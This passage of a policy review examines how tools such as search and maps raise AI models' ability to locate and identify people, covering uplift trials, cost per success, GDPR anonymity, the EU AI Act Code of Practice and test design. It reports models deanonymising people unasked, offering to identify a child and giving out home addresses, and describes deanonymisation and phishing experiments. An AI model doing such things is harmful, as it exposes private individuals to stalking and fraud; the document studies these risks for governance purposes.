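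Zhang, Knight and colleagues also tested models without people, so their study has close to three of the four groups. On one multiple-choice test, novices with only the internet scored 10.4%, models alone averaged 41.1%, and novices with both scored 41.3%. Access to the models raised novices' scores by about 31 points, but novices with both scored only 0.2 points above the models' own average. Depending on which groups they compared, researchers could use this test to report that models give a large uplift or that tools make no difference.

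On a second test, novices with both the models and internet access scored 27.8%, while the models alone averaged 10.7%. The person and the internet seem to have helped a lot, but a few participants found some of the test's questions online, so part of the gain may come from looking up answers.

Uplift also depends on what the control group already has. In one long task, every participant received the published paper that the task was based on. Participants with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang, Knight and colleagues suspect that having the paper removed the need to find sources, which a model might have helped with. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable than the others.

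#### An internet without AI

It is getting harder to arrange a control group that uses the internet without AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines now include AI, so control participants may get help from it. Participants can also use a chatbot at home between sessions. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, but 4 of the 76 people in their control group still reported using them occasionally.

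A control group without AI shows how much AI in general has changed a risk. When deciding whether to release a new model, comparing it with the AI that people can already use makes more sense. In Wen and Li's experiment, the open-weight Kimi K3 with search named people about as often as the best closed models did. A new closed model of the same ability might show large uplift over a search engine and almost none over Kimi K3.

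#### How skilled the users were

One of the people who ran the laboratory trial wrote a commentary on it, published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. The writer points out that such trials measure a combination of what a model can do and how well participants use it, so they may understate what a skilled person could get from the same model. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image for advice. However, people who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this, so more practice might not have been enough to improve their results.

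The models were also at fault, because they often gave wrong advice. In one laboratory task, 56 people with models appeared to have chosen the right materials but only 12 finished, which suggested that the main obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (November 2026) reviewed the notebooks and chat transcripts and found that only 29 people had used an approach that could have worked. Up to 41% of those 29 succeeded. They also reported that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly written requests. Future trials may therefore find more uplift even if people are no better at using AI.

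Some researchers doubt that uplift trials should aim for a single number. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot, argues that trials should describe how AI changes what people do rather than test whether uplift occurred. That is sensible for a pilot, and the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues shows how useful such descriptions can be. But someone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how large the effect is.

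### Finding people with and without AI

None of the experiments described so far on locating, naming or profiling people has all four groups. Most have no human participants except as targets or judges, and the rest usually compare people against AI rather than testing people who use it.

For photographs, DoxBench comes closest to such a trial. People with internet search placed 6.0% of its photos within the threshold, and o3 without tools placed 14.7%. In the later test on 50 other images, o3 with search placed 34%. If a person with neither search nor a model would place none, then o3 and search together add about 13 points more than the sum of what each adds alone. But the 34% comes from different images and has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true interaction could be close to zero. More importantly, nobody tested people who were using o3.

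In research on naming people, Wen and Li include the two groups needed for a tool ablation but no group of people searching by hand. Kim and colleagues compare tool levels, also without such a group, and Lermen and colleagues did not test human investigators either.

Heiding and colleagues' phishing trial included people working with AI, and their emails did about as well as those the AI tool produced alone. But the human experts had not researched individual recipients, so the trial doesn't show how well a person with a search engine and no model would do.

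A proper trial looks feasible. Researchers could recruit volunteers who agree to let others look for them, then randomly assign searchers to the four groups, with an agent working alone as a fifth. The trial wouldn't need a laboratory, so it should cost much less than the $1.9 million figure METR gives for the biology trial. The volunteers might be easier to find than people who value their privacy, but that would affect all the groups, so the comparison would still be informative.

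The slowness of trials is a bigger problem. The biology trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and companies launched four leading models while it was under way. The models tested in a people-finding trial would probably also no longer be the best available by the time the results came out.

### Agents that need no skilled user

Uplift trials suit chatbots whose users have to ask the questions, check the answers and act on them. Lermen and colleagues' agent needs only a starting profile. It chooses the searches and weighs the evidence itself, so a novice and an experienced investigator who gave it the same profile would get about the same answer.

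The uplift from such an agent depends mostly on who is in the control group. Suppose the agent names 60% of targets, a novice with a search engine names 5%, and an investigator names 65%. The uplift is 55 percentage points for the novice, while the investigator would do slightly better without the agent. The agent is equally capable in both cases, but it lets more people do almost as well as an investigator.

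Human help may even lower a model's score. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that models alone often outscored novices using models. If the same is true of finding people, a trial that makes every participant work through a chatbot would underestimate what an agent could do alone.

Some harms also occur when the user isn't trying to identify anyone. Meta AI offered to identify a child in a video, and Claude 4.5 often linked anonymous records to named people during ordinary analysis. To measure such harms, a trial would need a control group that watches the video or analyses the data without AI. Most of that group would presumably never try to identify anyone, so nearly all the harm would count as uplift. A trial that told both groups to identify someone would miss it.

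Designers of uplift trials acknowledge part of this problem. Hong and colleagues say their results may not hold once developers build further tools on top of the models. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that more autonomous systems may change how people and AI work together in ways its framework can't fully anticipate.

### Counting cost and scale

Success rates in an uplift trial come from people who each make a limited number of attempts. An agent can make thousands, so the cost of each attempt matters as well:

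People found = (budget ÷ cost per attempt) × success rate

In Wen and Li's search of 1,250 interviews, the agent found a consistent match for 43, or 3.4%, which would look like failure in an uplift trial. But if each attempt cost 50 cents, the upper limit Li reported for an earlier agent, four attempts at every interview would cost $2,500, or about $58 per match. At an hour per interview, a person would need 1,250 hours, or about 31 working weeks, to go through them once.

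An AI system can therefore do more harm than a person even when it is worse at the task, as it was in Czybik and colleagues' phishing trial. At the rates they measured, their human writer would get about 83 clicks from a 40-hour week, and the AI could get the same number for $24.

Mistakes multiply in the same way. If Lermen and colleagues' agent kept the error rate it had on Hacker News, someone who ran it on 10,000 similar profiles would attach the wrong name to about 740. An assessment that counts only correct identifications would leave out anyone blamed or harassed for somebody else's posts.

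Measuring time can also show an effect that success rates don't. On one of the laboratory tasks, people with access to models succeeded about six days sooner on average, although the difference in how many succeeded could have been due to chance. A few days could matter a great deal to someone trying to find a person who has just moved house to escape them.

Cost is a poor measure of the danger to a single victim, though. A stalker with one target may be willing to search for weeks, so cutting the cost from $90 to $4 changes little if the stalker would have succeeded anyway. A better measure is whether the system, given unlimited attempts, finds people whom a determined searcher could not. For a fraudster with 10,000 possible victims, the cost per success matters most, and a system that fails 95% of the time may still be worth running.

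Costs also go out of date quickly as models get cheaper, and they depend on what the agent has to pay for. Reporting the number of model calls and searches per success would let others recalculate the cost at new prices. They could also estimate how much a limit on bulk searches, like the one Lermen and colleagues recommend for platforms, might slow an attacker.

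## What laws and company frameworks require to be assessed

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), also takes into account the time and money needed to find someone, because it covers only information about people whom somebody could realistically identify. The newer AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on the companies that develop the most advanced models, so those duties depend on the model rather than on a particular piece of information and who might obtain it.

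### When a person counts as identifiable

The GDPR applies to *personal data*, meaning information that relates to an "identified or identifiable" person, but not to anonymous data. A person is identifiable if someone could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of Europe's privacy regulators, explains this phrase in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The guidelines are a draft, open for comment until 30 October 2026 (Chatzitheodorou, *It's all 'relative'*, 2026), so details may change.

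The EDPB considers a person identified, even without a name, when someone distinguishes them from others in some context and could therefore treat them differently. Its example is a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. By this standard, some of the nameless profiles that AutoProfiler compiled probably already identify their subjects.

The "means" cover "anything from simply reading a document to making a web search", as well as much more complex analysis. They include other people's means, so a company that can't re-identify anyone itself but could easily hire a firm to do it still has the means. An agent that anyone can run for a few dollars surely counts too, no matter who supplies its search engine.

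Regulators can disregard a method of identifying someone only if the chance of identification is insignificant in practice, because the method is impossible, is against the law, or takes disproportionate time, cost and labour. The EDPB assumes that people obey the law unless there is good evidence that they won't, such as past breaches in similar situations. It also does not treat a ban in a contract as a legal prohibition, so a chatbot's terms of service give limited protection. A chatbot's refusals probably don't help much either, as long as someone can do the same job with an open-weight model that doesn't refuse.

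The EDPB also wants regulators and companies to consider whether a technique is precise and reliable enough to single someone out. An agent that names the wrong person nine times out of ten might not turn a record into personal data.

### The ruling in EDPS v SRB

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, applied the test in September 2025 in a dispute unrelated to AI (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, an EU agency called the Single Resolution Board (SRB) had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors. The SRB collected comments from them and sent some to the consulting firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names. Only the SRB could match the codes to people.

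The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the Single Resolution Board (SRB) should have informed people of who would receive their data. A lower court annulled that decision in 2023, and the Court of Justice then set aside that judgment.

The EDPS won the appeal. According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions. It also judged the duty to inform people from the SRB's viewpoint at the time of collection, when the SRB knew who they were. But the Court rejected the EDPS's argument that coded data is always personal. A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data* quotes its finding that such data is not necessarily personal "in all cases and for every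 person". If a recipient has no realistic way to identify anyone, the data can be anonymous for that recipient.

The same transcript can therefore be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending partly on their tools. But the EDPB, drawing on the same ruling, says that if an organisation is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who could identify the people in it, the data becomes personal for that organisation too.

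#### The attempt to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing part of this ruling into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would not necessarily be personal data for one organisation just because another could identify the person. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, two regulators, the EDPB and the EDPS, objected that the change took one element of the ruling out of context and narrowed the concept of personal data.

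National governments apparently agreed. A leaked draft from February 2026 dropped the new definition, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. In July an Estonian lawmaker drafting the European Parliament's position also opposed the change, Tar (2026) reported in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*.

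EU governments settled their joint position in October, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for coded data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Parliament had not yet agreed its own position at that point, and final negotiations can start only once it has. The existing definition applies until those negotiations finish.

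### A redacted transcript and a cheap agent

Suppose that in 2022 a European university interviewed a scientist about a research project, masked the scientist's name, employer and city, destroyed its records of who took part, and published the transcript. To name the scientist, a stranger might have had to spend two days reading papers in an unfamiliar field, which would have taken perhaps €600 of labour and might still have failed. The university could reasonably have called the transcript anonymous. However, a close colleague might have recognised the project at once, and the EDPB includes colleagues among the people whose ability to identify someone may matter.

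By 2026, an agent like Li's could search for the scientist in about four minutes for less than 50 cents. Running the search four times to check that the same name keeps coming up would cost about €2. This probably changes the answer to the legal question, even though the transcript is the same.

Under the EDPB's steps, the transcript clearly relates to the scientist, since it describes their work and opinions. The university published it, so the relevant readers include anyone with an internet connection. The agent is available, costs very little and needs no special skill to use. If it names the scientist reliably, the chance of identification is no longer insignificant, and the transcript is personal data again. The test covers possible identification, so this would be true even if nobody had run the agent on the transcript yet.

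The university would then be accountable for keeping the transcript on its website. It might have to rewrite the text, restrict access or take it down, but it couldn't recall copies already downloaded. For this reason, the EDPB recommends reassessing anonymised data from time to time. It also expects organisations to consider foreseeable technology, so a university that publishes a similar transcript today would find it hard to argue that it couldn't have foreseen better agents.

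A dataset counts as anonymous only if everyone in it is protected from identification. In a European collection, the roughly 3% of interviews that Wen and Li's agent matched would be enough to bring the whole file, including the unmatched interviews, under the GDPR, unless the university handled the matched interviews separately.

The Commission's amendment would have helped organisations that can't identify people themselves, even if someone else can. It would have made little difference here, because almost any organisation can afford the agent and use it to identify people.

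#### Taking away the search engine

If the university instead takes the transcript offline and gives it to one research group, which can read it only on computers with no internet access, the transcript might still be anonymous for that group. Under what the EDPB calls the *contextual approach*, anonymity depends on what each recipient can do. The EDPB also allows a stricter *simplified approach* that ignores differences between recipients.

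A few years ago, cutting off the internet would have removed most of the risk, but it removes less now because the group could install an open-weight model on those computers. Such models named some of the people in Wen and Li's experiment without any search, although they would probably recognise an ordinary scientist less often. Under the GDPR test, a model's ability to recognise people unaided counts as one of the group's means of identifying them, as a search engine would.

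### Photographs of places

A photo can be personal data even if nobody is in it. The EDPB explains that information about an object, such as a house, relates to a person when someone uses it to evaluate or influence that person, or when using it could affect their rights. So a photo of an empty porch may relate to the resident once someone uses it to find them. The GDPR test has no fixed distance, unlike California's law, which uses a radius of 1,850 feet.

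*Nowhere to Hide*, a report by the campaign group Privacy International and three universities, examines this kind of location guessing. It lists covert surveillance, doxxing and discriminatory policing among the immediate risks. It warns that social media companies could make money from locations they infer, and that people may become less willing to speak out or protest. Some of these harms don't require an exact address. A rough guess, which a model can often make without tools, is enough to show that someone was in a certain city on the day of a demonstration.

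The report's summary overstates the technology by suggesting that models can locate any given photo quickly and accurately. The best model without tools came within the California distance less than a fifth of the time on DoxBench's photos. The legal concern remains, because a platform with billions of photos could learn a lot even from a method that usually fails.

Privacy International finds gaps in who is accountable for these models and calls for more consistent risk assessment, mitigation and governance. That seems right, because under the GDPR a company that uses a photo to locate a customer is responsible for doing so, but it is much less clear what the model's developer should have tested beforehand.

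### Models and systems in the AI Act

The AI Act treats a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks, as a component. The model becomes part of an *AI system* when somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface. For example, ChatGPT is a system that combines the model GPT-5 with an interface, hidden instructions, filters and a search engine.

The Act's duties for AI systems depend mostly on what a system is used for, and the strictest apply to uses such as hiring and policing. A general chatbot that can search the web is not automatically subject to them. The Act also bans AI systems that build face recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately. That ban could apply to a face search engine like the one used with the I-XRAY glasses, but not to the language model that read the results.

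A separate set of duties applies to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, roughly the most capable ones. Their developers must assess and reduce risks that could spread widely across the EU. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the details are in a voluntary code, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act.

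The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese developers of Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM are not on the list. Developers that don't sign must still follow the Act and show in some other way that they do.

### How the Code treats tools

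The safety chapter tells companies to consider the system around a model and other software the model may become part of, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. The same paragraph states that the chapter applies to models "and not AI systems", which on its own would suggest testing a model without its search engine. Several later passages mention tools directly.

| Part of the chapter | Operative words | Practical effect |
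|---|---|---|
| Definition of "model" | "versions with access to different tools" | GPT-5 with search and GPT-5 without it are two versions of one model |
| Sources of risk | "access to tools (including other AI models/systems)" | A search engine can be a source of risk even if the model is unchanged |
| Testing | "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access" | Tests should match how people are expected to use the model |
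| Updating a report | "access to additional tools" | A new tool can require a new assessment |

*Scaffolding* is the software that runs a model in a loop, passes it tool results and stores its notes. The chapter counts tool access among a model's *affordances*, which are the tools, data and permissions the model can use once deployed. It also lists the number of users and the degree of human oversight as possible sources of risk, so it treats a model's risk as depending on much of how the model is deployed.

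The testing rule matters most for locating and naming people. With search, o3 placed about twice as many of Luo and colleagues' street views within the threshold as it did without search, so a company planning to release o3 with search could not rely on a score measured without it. Samwald and colleagues also require tests to match what people misusing the model could get out of it. A company that sells access to a model without tools should therefore test it with a search engine if an attacker could easily connect one.

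Apart from its own plans, a company has to match only those ways of using similar models that it knows about and can't rule out for its own model. It may never hear that a small firm has connected the company's model to a database of public records.

#### Adding a tool after release

Before putting a model on the market, a company must send the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. If the company later adds a tool, it may have to repeat the full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

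A new tool triggers the first rule only if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that adding it seriously undermines the company's earlier reasons for accepting the risks. If the original report never considered whether the model could find people, adding a search engine may not undermine anything in it. Whether the rule applies therefore depends largely on which risks the company originally had to consider.

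#### Whether finding people is a systemic risk

Companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Finding or identifying people is not one of them. Privacy is on a longer list of examples that companies must use when they look for other systemic risks, and they then decide which of those risks apply to their model.

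A company could argue that identifying people doesn't qualify as a systemic risk. A systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and the open-weight Kimi K3 with search roughly matched the best closed models at naming people. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, and one stalker finding one victim doesn't have that effect.

There are also good arguments for treating mass identification as a systemic risk. Newer models recognise more authors unaided than older ones did, so some of this ability seems to come with the most advanced models. An agent that costs a few dollars per person could expose many thousands of people, who couldn't easily become anonymous again, and the chapter lists scale and irreversibility among the signs of a systemic risk. On balance, mass identification seems to belong in these assessments, while a single stalking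 case probably falls outside them, however serious it is for the victim.

Targeted phishing fits the chapter better. The chapter's description of harmful manipulation includes "personalised targeting" of large populations, and fraud against thousands of people could plausibly count. But the concern there is mainly how well a model persuades people, whereas the phishing experiments suggest that search is the main reason targeting is cheap.

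Companies must also report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. A leak of home addresses might qualify, and reporting would at least create a record of cases like Grok's.

### Enforcement so far

These rules have been enforceable only since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, run its own tests and request corrections (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*). It can also restrict access to a model, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

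The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The AI Office also has the power to run its own tests. This could matter a lot here, because it could give a model a search engine and measure what changes, whether or not the developer had done so.

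Martino Lena objects that developers still decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, and that nobody makes them disclose that these are choices. This is a little too strong for companies that follow the Code, because they must justify their judgment that a risk is acceptable and keep a record of key decisions for the AI Office. But they have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether a company considered identification and dismissed it or never considered it.

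### US guidance

American guidance is voluntary and treats privacy more directly. In July 2024, the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile of generative AI risks that lists data privacy as one of twelve. It covers de-anonymisation, the exposure of location data, and the risk that a model may infer sensitive facts by combining information from different sources. This last risk fairly describes what a search agent does, but the profile sets no test or threshold for it.

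NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, has concentrated on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The mission the government announced for it in June 2025 did not include testing whether models can find private individuals.

### Company frameworks

The Code requires each signatory to have a written safety framework that sets out levels of risk, defined by what a model can do, and the points at which the company will run further tests. A change in affordances can be one of these points. Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its practices fit the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

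The largest developers had such frameworks before the Code existed, which also focused on catastrophes. In April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time set thresholds for weapons and for automating AI research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covered similar risks, plus harmful manipulation. None of the three set a threshold for locating or identifying people.

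Reports on individual products, known as *system cards*, can go further. OpenAI's February 2025 card for deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes long reports, treated privacy as a risk because the feature could gather scattered facts about one person. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for things like a private person's home address, even if the address was online. It also tested the model for dangerous abilities with and without browsing, which is close to a tool ablation, but those tests covered areas like cybersecurity and biology. For privacy, it focused on refusals, which are weak evidence of what the model could find.

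OpenAI has also based safeguards on a whole product, ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. When it released the agent in July 2025, it applied the protections it reserves for models with high biological capability as a precaution.

The frameworks differed in what triggered a new assessment. OpenAI's could require one for an existing model when a significant new feature made earlier findings outdated. Anthropic's main triggers were a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model. A new search tool fits more naturally under OpenAI's rule. But under either framework, a tool could double the number of home addresses a model finds without changing any score the company had promised to track.

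## Should a model and its tools be assessed together?

A company could close this gap by retesting its model whenever it adds a tool that might help find people. But people disagree about whether to test the model and its tools together. Some would assess the model alone, because it stays the same while everything around it changes. Others would assess the whole product, including its users and safeguards, or focus on the databases and search services that supply the addresses.

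### Assessing the model alone

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are the same whatever tools it is connected to, and one company decides whether to release them. If the company publishes them, as the developer of Kimi K3 did, anyone can connect the model to any tool, and the company can't take the weights back. It therefore has to decide before anyone knows which tools people will add.

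Some problems are also easiest to fix in the model. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) argues that "it sometimes makes sense to perform safety interventions at the model level". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a model that repeats sensitive training data. Fixing the model once is more reliable than asking every company that builds on it to add its own filter. This is probably also true of Claude Fable 5.2's ability to recognise authors, which needs no tools.

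These are good arguments for changing the model, but they are less helpful in deciding what to test. A company could test a model with a search engine attached and then retrain the model to fix any problems.

Tests without tools can also rank models in the wrong order. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.3 failed a test of its written answers less often than GPT-5.2 did (9.4% against 17.0%), but it took unsafe actions with tools more than twice as often (16.8% against 8.0%). The tool test gave each model 400 scenarios, so the difference there is unlikely to be due to chance.

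Scores for finding people can mislead in a similar way. In Wen and Li's experiment, two open-weight models scored very differently without search but about equally well with it. A company therefore can't estimate the danger by multiplying a model's tool-free score by a standard factor.

Testers could assess some of a model's tool use without connecting it to any particular tool, by giving every model the same saved search results and checking whether it picks out the right person. This test would be cheap and repeatable, but it would not measure how well the model searches, which was the harder part on the open web.

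Part of this disagreement is about the word "capability". *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) distinguishes a generic ability, such as being able to hit a home run, from a specific one, such as being able to hit one on the next pitch. A model with no search engine may have the generic ability to find people even though it can't find anyone at the moment. To measure that ability, testers have to give the model tools.

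### Assessing the model with its tools

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case for including tools. It defines a system's *absolute capabilities* as everything the system could do with any tools at all, and its *contextual capabilities* as what it can do now with the tools it has. *Reachable capabilities* are the contextual capabilities plus what the system could do with further tools it could obtain from its current situation. For example, GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but with a browser it could open an online calculator. Similarly, an agent with only a browser can reach a people-search site, so a test that blocks such sites would underestimate what the agent can find.

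On this view, giving a model a new search engine leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged but can still make it more harmful. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend that "decisions that expand the affordances available to AI systems should be subject to auditing". They were writing about catastrophes and set smaller risks aside, so applying their recommendation to tools that find home addresses goes further than they did. Their reasoning still seems to apply well, because search and maps made the same models much better at working out where photos were taken.

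*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that testers may give a model weaker tools and fewer attempts than its later users will have. It also points out that tests of capability don't directly measure risk. In Ko and colleagues' InferLink results, for example, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 were about equally good at matching people when asked, but Claude 4.5 did it unasked far more often, a difference that a test of ability alone would have missed.

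Sharkey and colleagues propose testing what a system tends to do as well as what it can do. They concede that tendencies are harder to measure, because that takes a representative sample of situations, whereas one success is enough to prove an ability. They also count guardrails and the number of users among a system's affordances, so their approach comes close to assessing the whole deployment.

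### Assessing the whole deployment

Arvind Narayanan, who co-developed the Netflix attack, is a prominent critic of testing models in isolation. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that safety "depends to a large extent on the context and the environment". Their main example is phishing. A phishing email can look just like an ordinary work email, and the harmful part is the page it links to, which the model never sees. The model therefore can't reliably refuse to write phishing emails unless it refuses to write emails at all.

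Someone looking for an old school friend and someone looking for a former partner who has fled may type the same request. The model can't tell them apart, but a company that sees the account's other activity sometimes could.

Research from 2026 further supports this view. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that changing the system prompt, the standing instructions usually written by the application's developer, can change how safe the same model appears by 57 percentage points. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that access to search changes a model's answers, and recommends testing the interfaces that people actually use. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) similarly argues that evaluators should ask whether the system will behave as intended "under change, at scale", rather than how good the model is.

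Narayanan and Kapoor also say that trying to fix safety in the model alone is unlikely to achieve much. That claim is probably too strong when the model is being used to find people. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined Futurism's requests for home addresses, and a refusal may be enough to deter a casual stalker. Cullen, replying to their essay, objects to any blanket rule about where safety measures belong. Narayanan and Kapoor do allow a few exceptions, such as a model that repeats copyrighted text from memory, and a model that repeats a memorised private phone number could reasonably be another.

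The defences they prefer have weaknesses too. They recommend email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses against phishing, but the university filters that Czybik and colleagues tested let almost every email through.

Open weights are a more basic difficulty, because a model run at home has no company safeguards to assess. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. This would cover companies that rent out access to open models, but it would be hard to enforce against a private user. When a company hosts the model, monitoring has an advantage over refusals, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account together. That might catch someone who splits the search for a person into innocent-looking questions.

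### Acting on the data sources and tools

One view is that a model that finds a home address online has only found what somebody had already exposed, so the best place to act is wherever the information is kept. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that people who don't own or control a model should also take part in managing its risks. A platform can limit bulk downloads, and a records company can remove addresses, without the developer's cooperation. These steps make personal information harder for every model to collect, including models that people run at home.

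Regulators could monitor tools as well as models. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected public tools built on the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting tools to agents. The number of these tools grew from about 4,888 in January 2025 to about 177,000 in February 2026. Stein proposes extending oversight "beyond model outputs to the tool layer", and tested this with British financial authorities by tracking tools that can make payments. A privacy regulator could track tools for face search or personal records in the same way.

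It would need different categories, though. Stein expects tools that act, such as those that send money or control a computer, to increase risk more than tools that only read. But web search, which only reads, often contributes the most to turning a guess into a name. Stein's method also doesn't cover private tools, and it would stop being useful if agents began building their own tools as needed.

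Ko and colleagues show why it is hard to decide which sources to restrict. Their agents named people by combining clues that were harmless on their own. Nobody can take down every conference programme and hobby post, and removing a page doesn't erase what a model has already memorised. Ko and colleagues recommend that privacy tests measure which identities an agent can infer, as well as which information it opens or reveals.

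Even so, going from a name to an address usually depends on far fewer sources. At least some of the addresses Grok gave Futurism came from a data broker, and the I-XRAY glasses needed a face search engine and a records database. Restricting these sources would make it harder for an agent to find where the interviewed scientist lives, though it would not stop the agent from naming the scientist.

### Too many combinations of tools

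Testers who include tools have to choose which ones. Ten tools can form 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 sets of at least one tool.

Testing all 1,023 sets would cost between about $350,000 and $1.4 million if each test copied Lermen and colleagues' Hacker News experiment, with 338 people at one to four dollars each. A leading developer could afford that once. Twenty tools form more than a million sets, which would cost at least $350 million to test. Stein's collection contains nearly 16 billion possible pairs of tools.

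Shorter plans are possible, but each can miss something.

| Plan for ten tools | Tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every set | 1,023 | Tools that appear later |
| Each tool alone and each pair | 55 | Results that need three or more tools |
| All ten, then all but one | 11 | Smaller sets that work better |
| All ten together | 1 | Tools that mislead the model |

Testing a model only with every tool switched on can understate what an attacker could do, because an extra tool can make the model worse. Reverse image search made GPT-4o worse at locating photos, and an attacker who noticed this would switch it off. Leaving out one tool at a time would reveal a single misleading tool, but it can also make important tools look useless. Removing one of two similar search engines changes little, even if removing both would change a lot. Testing only pairs of tools would miss a chain like I-XRAY,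 which needed several tools in a row to get from a face to an address.

#### Testing the strongest plausible set

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) recommends testing for dangerous abilities with the best tools and other enhancements available. This could be manageable for tests of a model's ability to find people if testers chose a few tools for each harm, such as maps for photos, and search and a browser for names.

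Deciding what is plausible takes judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers will judge it well. A developer that builds the best possible attack may find a misuse it can't prevent, and would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor want outside groups to lead this work, which seems right.

Testing a model with the strongest set of tools also reveals little about ordinary use, such as an assistant identifying a child without being asked. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) recommends testing the full range of set-ups that developers and their customers intend to use, because changing the response format alone can shift measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) quotes an Anthropic report acknowledging that agents with many tools can behave in far more ways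 than researchers could test by hand. Much of this testing will therefore have to be automated.

#### Leaving a safety margin

Davidson and colleagues compared enhancements by estimating how much more computing power in training would have produced the same improvement. Teaching one model to use a web browser improved its results on a question-answering test by more than a 13-fold increase in training computing power would have, for about 0.01% of the original training cost. They also advise companies to treat any test result as a minimum and to restrict a model before it reaches the level considered dangerous. As an example of such a margin, they cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a dangerous task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10% of the time.

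The right margin for finding people is hard to determine. Search roughly doubled the share of homes that o3 placed within the threshold, while maps made Qwen about 15 times as likely to place a photo within 500 m. A margin wide enough for maps might restrict almost every model. Multiples also don't work when the score without the tool is zero, as it would be for a phone number the model has never seen. Davidson and colleagues recognise the same limit in their own measure, which is meaningless for tasks that no model could do without the tool.

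#### Retesting when a tool is added

Retesting a model when it gains a tool, as Sharkey and colleagues propose, would catch risks that a safety margin misses. Adding an eleventh tool creates 1,024 new combinations of tools, but a company could retest only when the new tool gives the model access to new information about people, such as faces, addresses or private messages, and not when it adds a calculator.

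Existing tools also change. A search engine indexes new pages every day, and someone interviewed about an unpublished project may become identifiable when the paper comes out. Companies would therefore also need to run some tests at regular intervals. Retesting works less well when users connect tools themselves, since the developer may never find out.

#### Testing the tool provider

Wen and Li kept the search service the same and varied the model. A test of tool providers would instead run one agent on several services and count how many consenting volunteers it finds with each. Application companies could use the results to choose a service, and the provider could see which of its sources helped the agent find the most volunteers.

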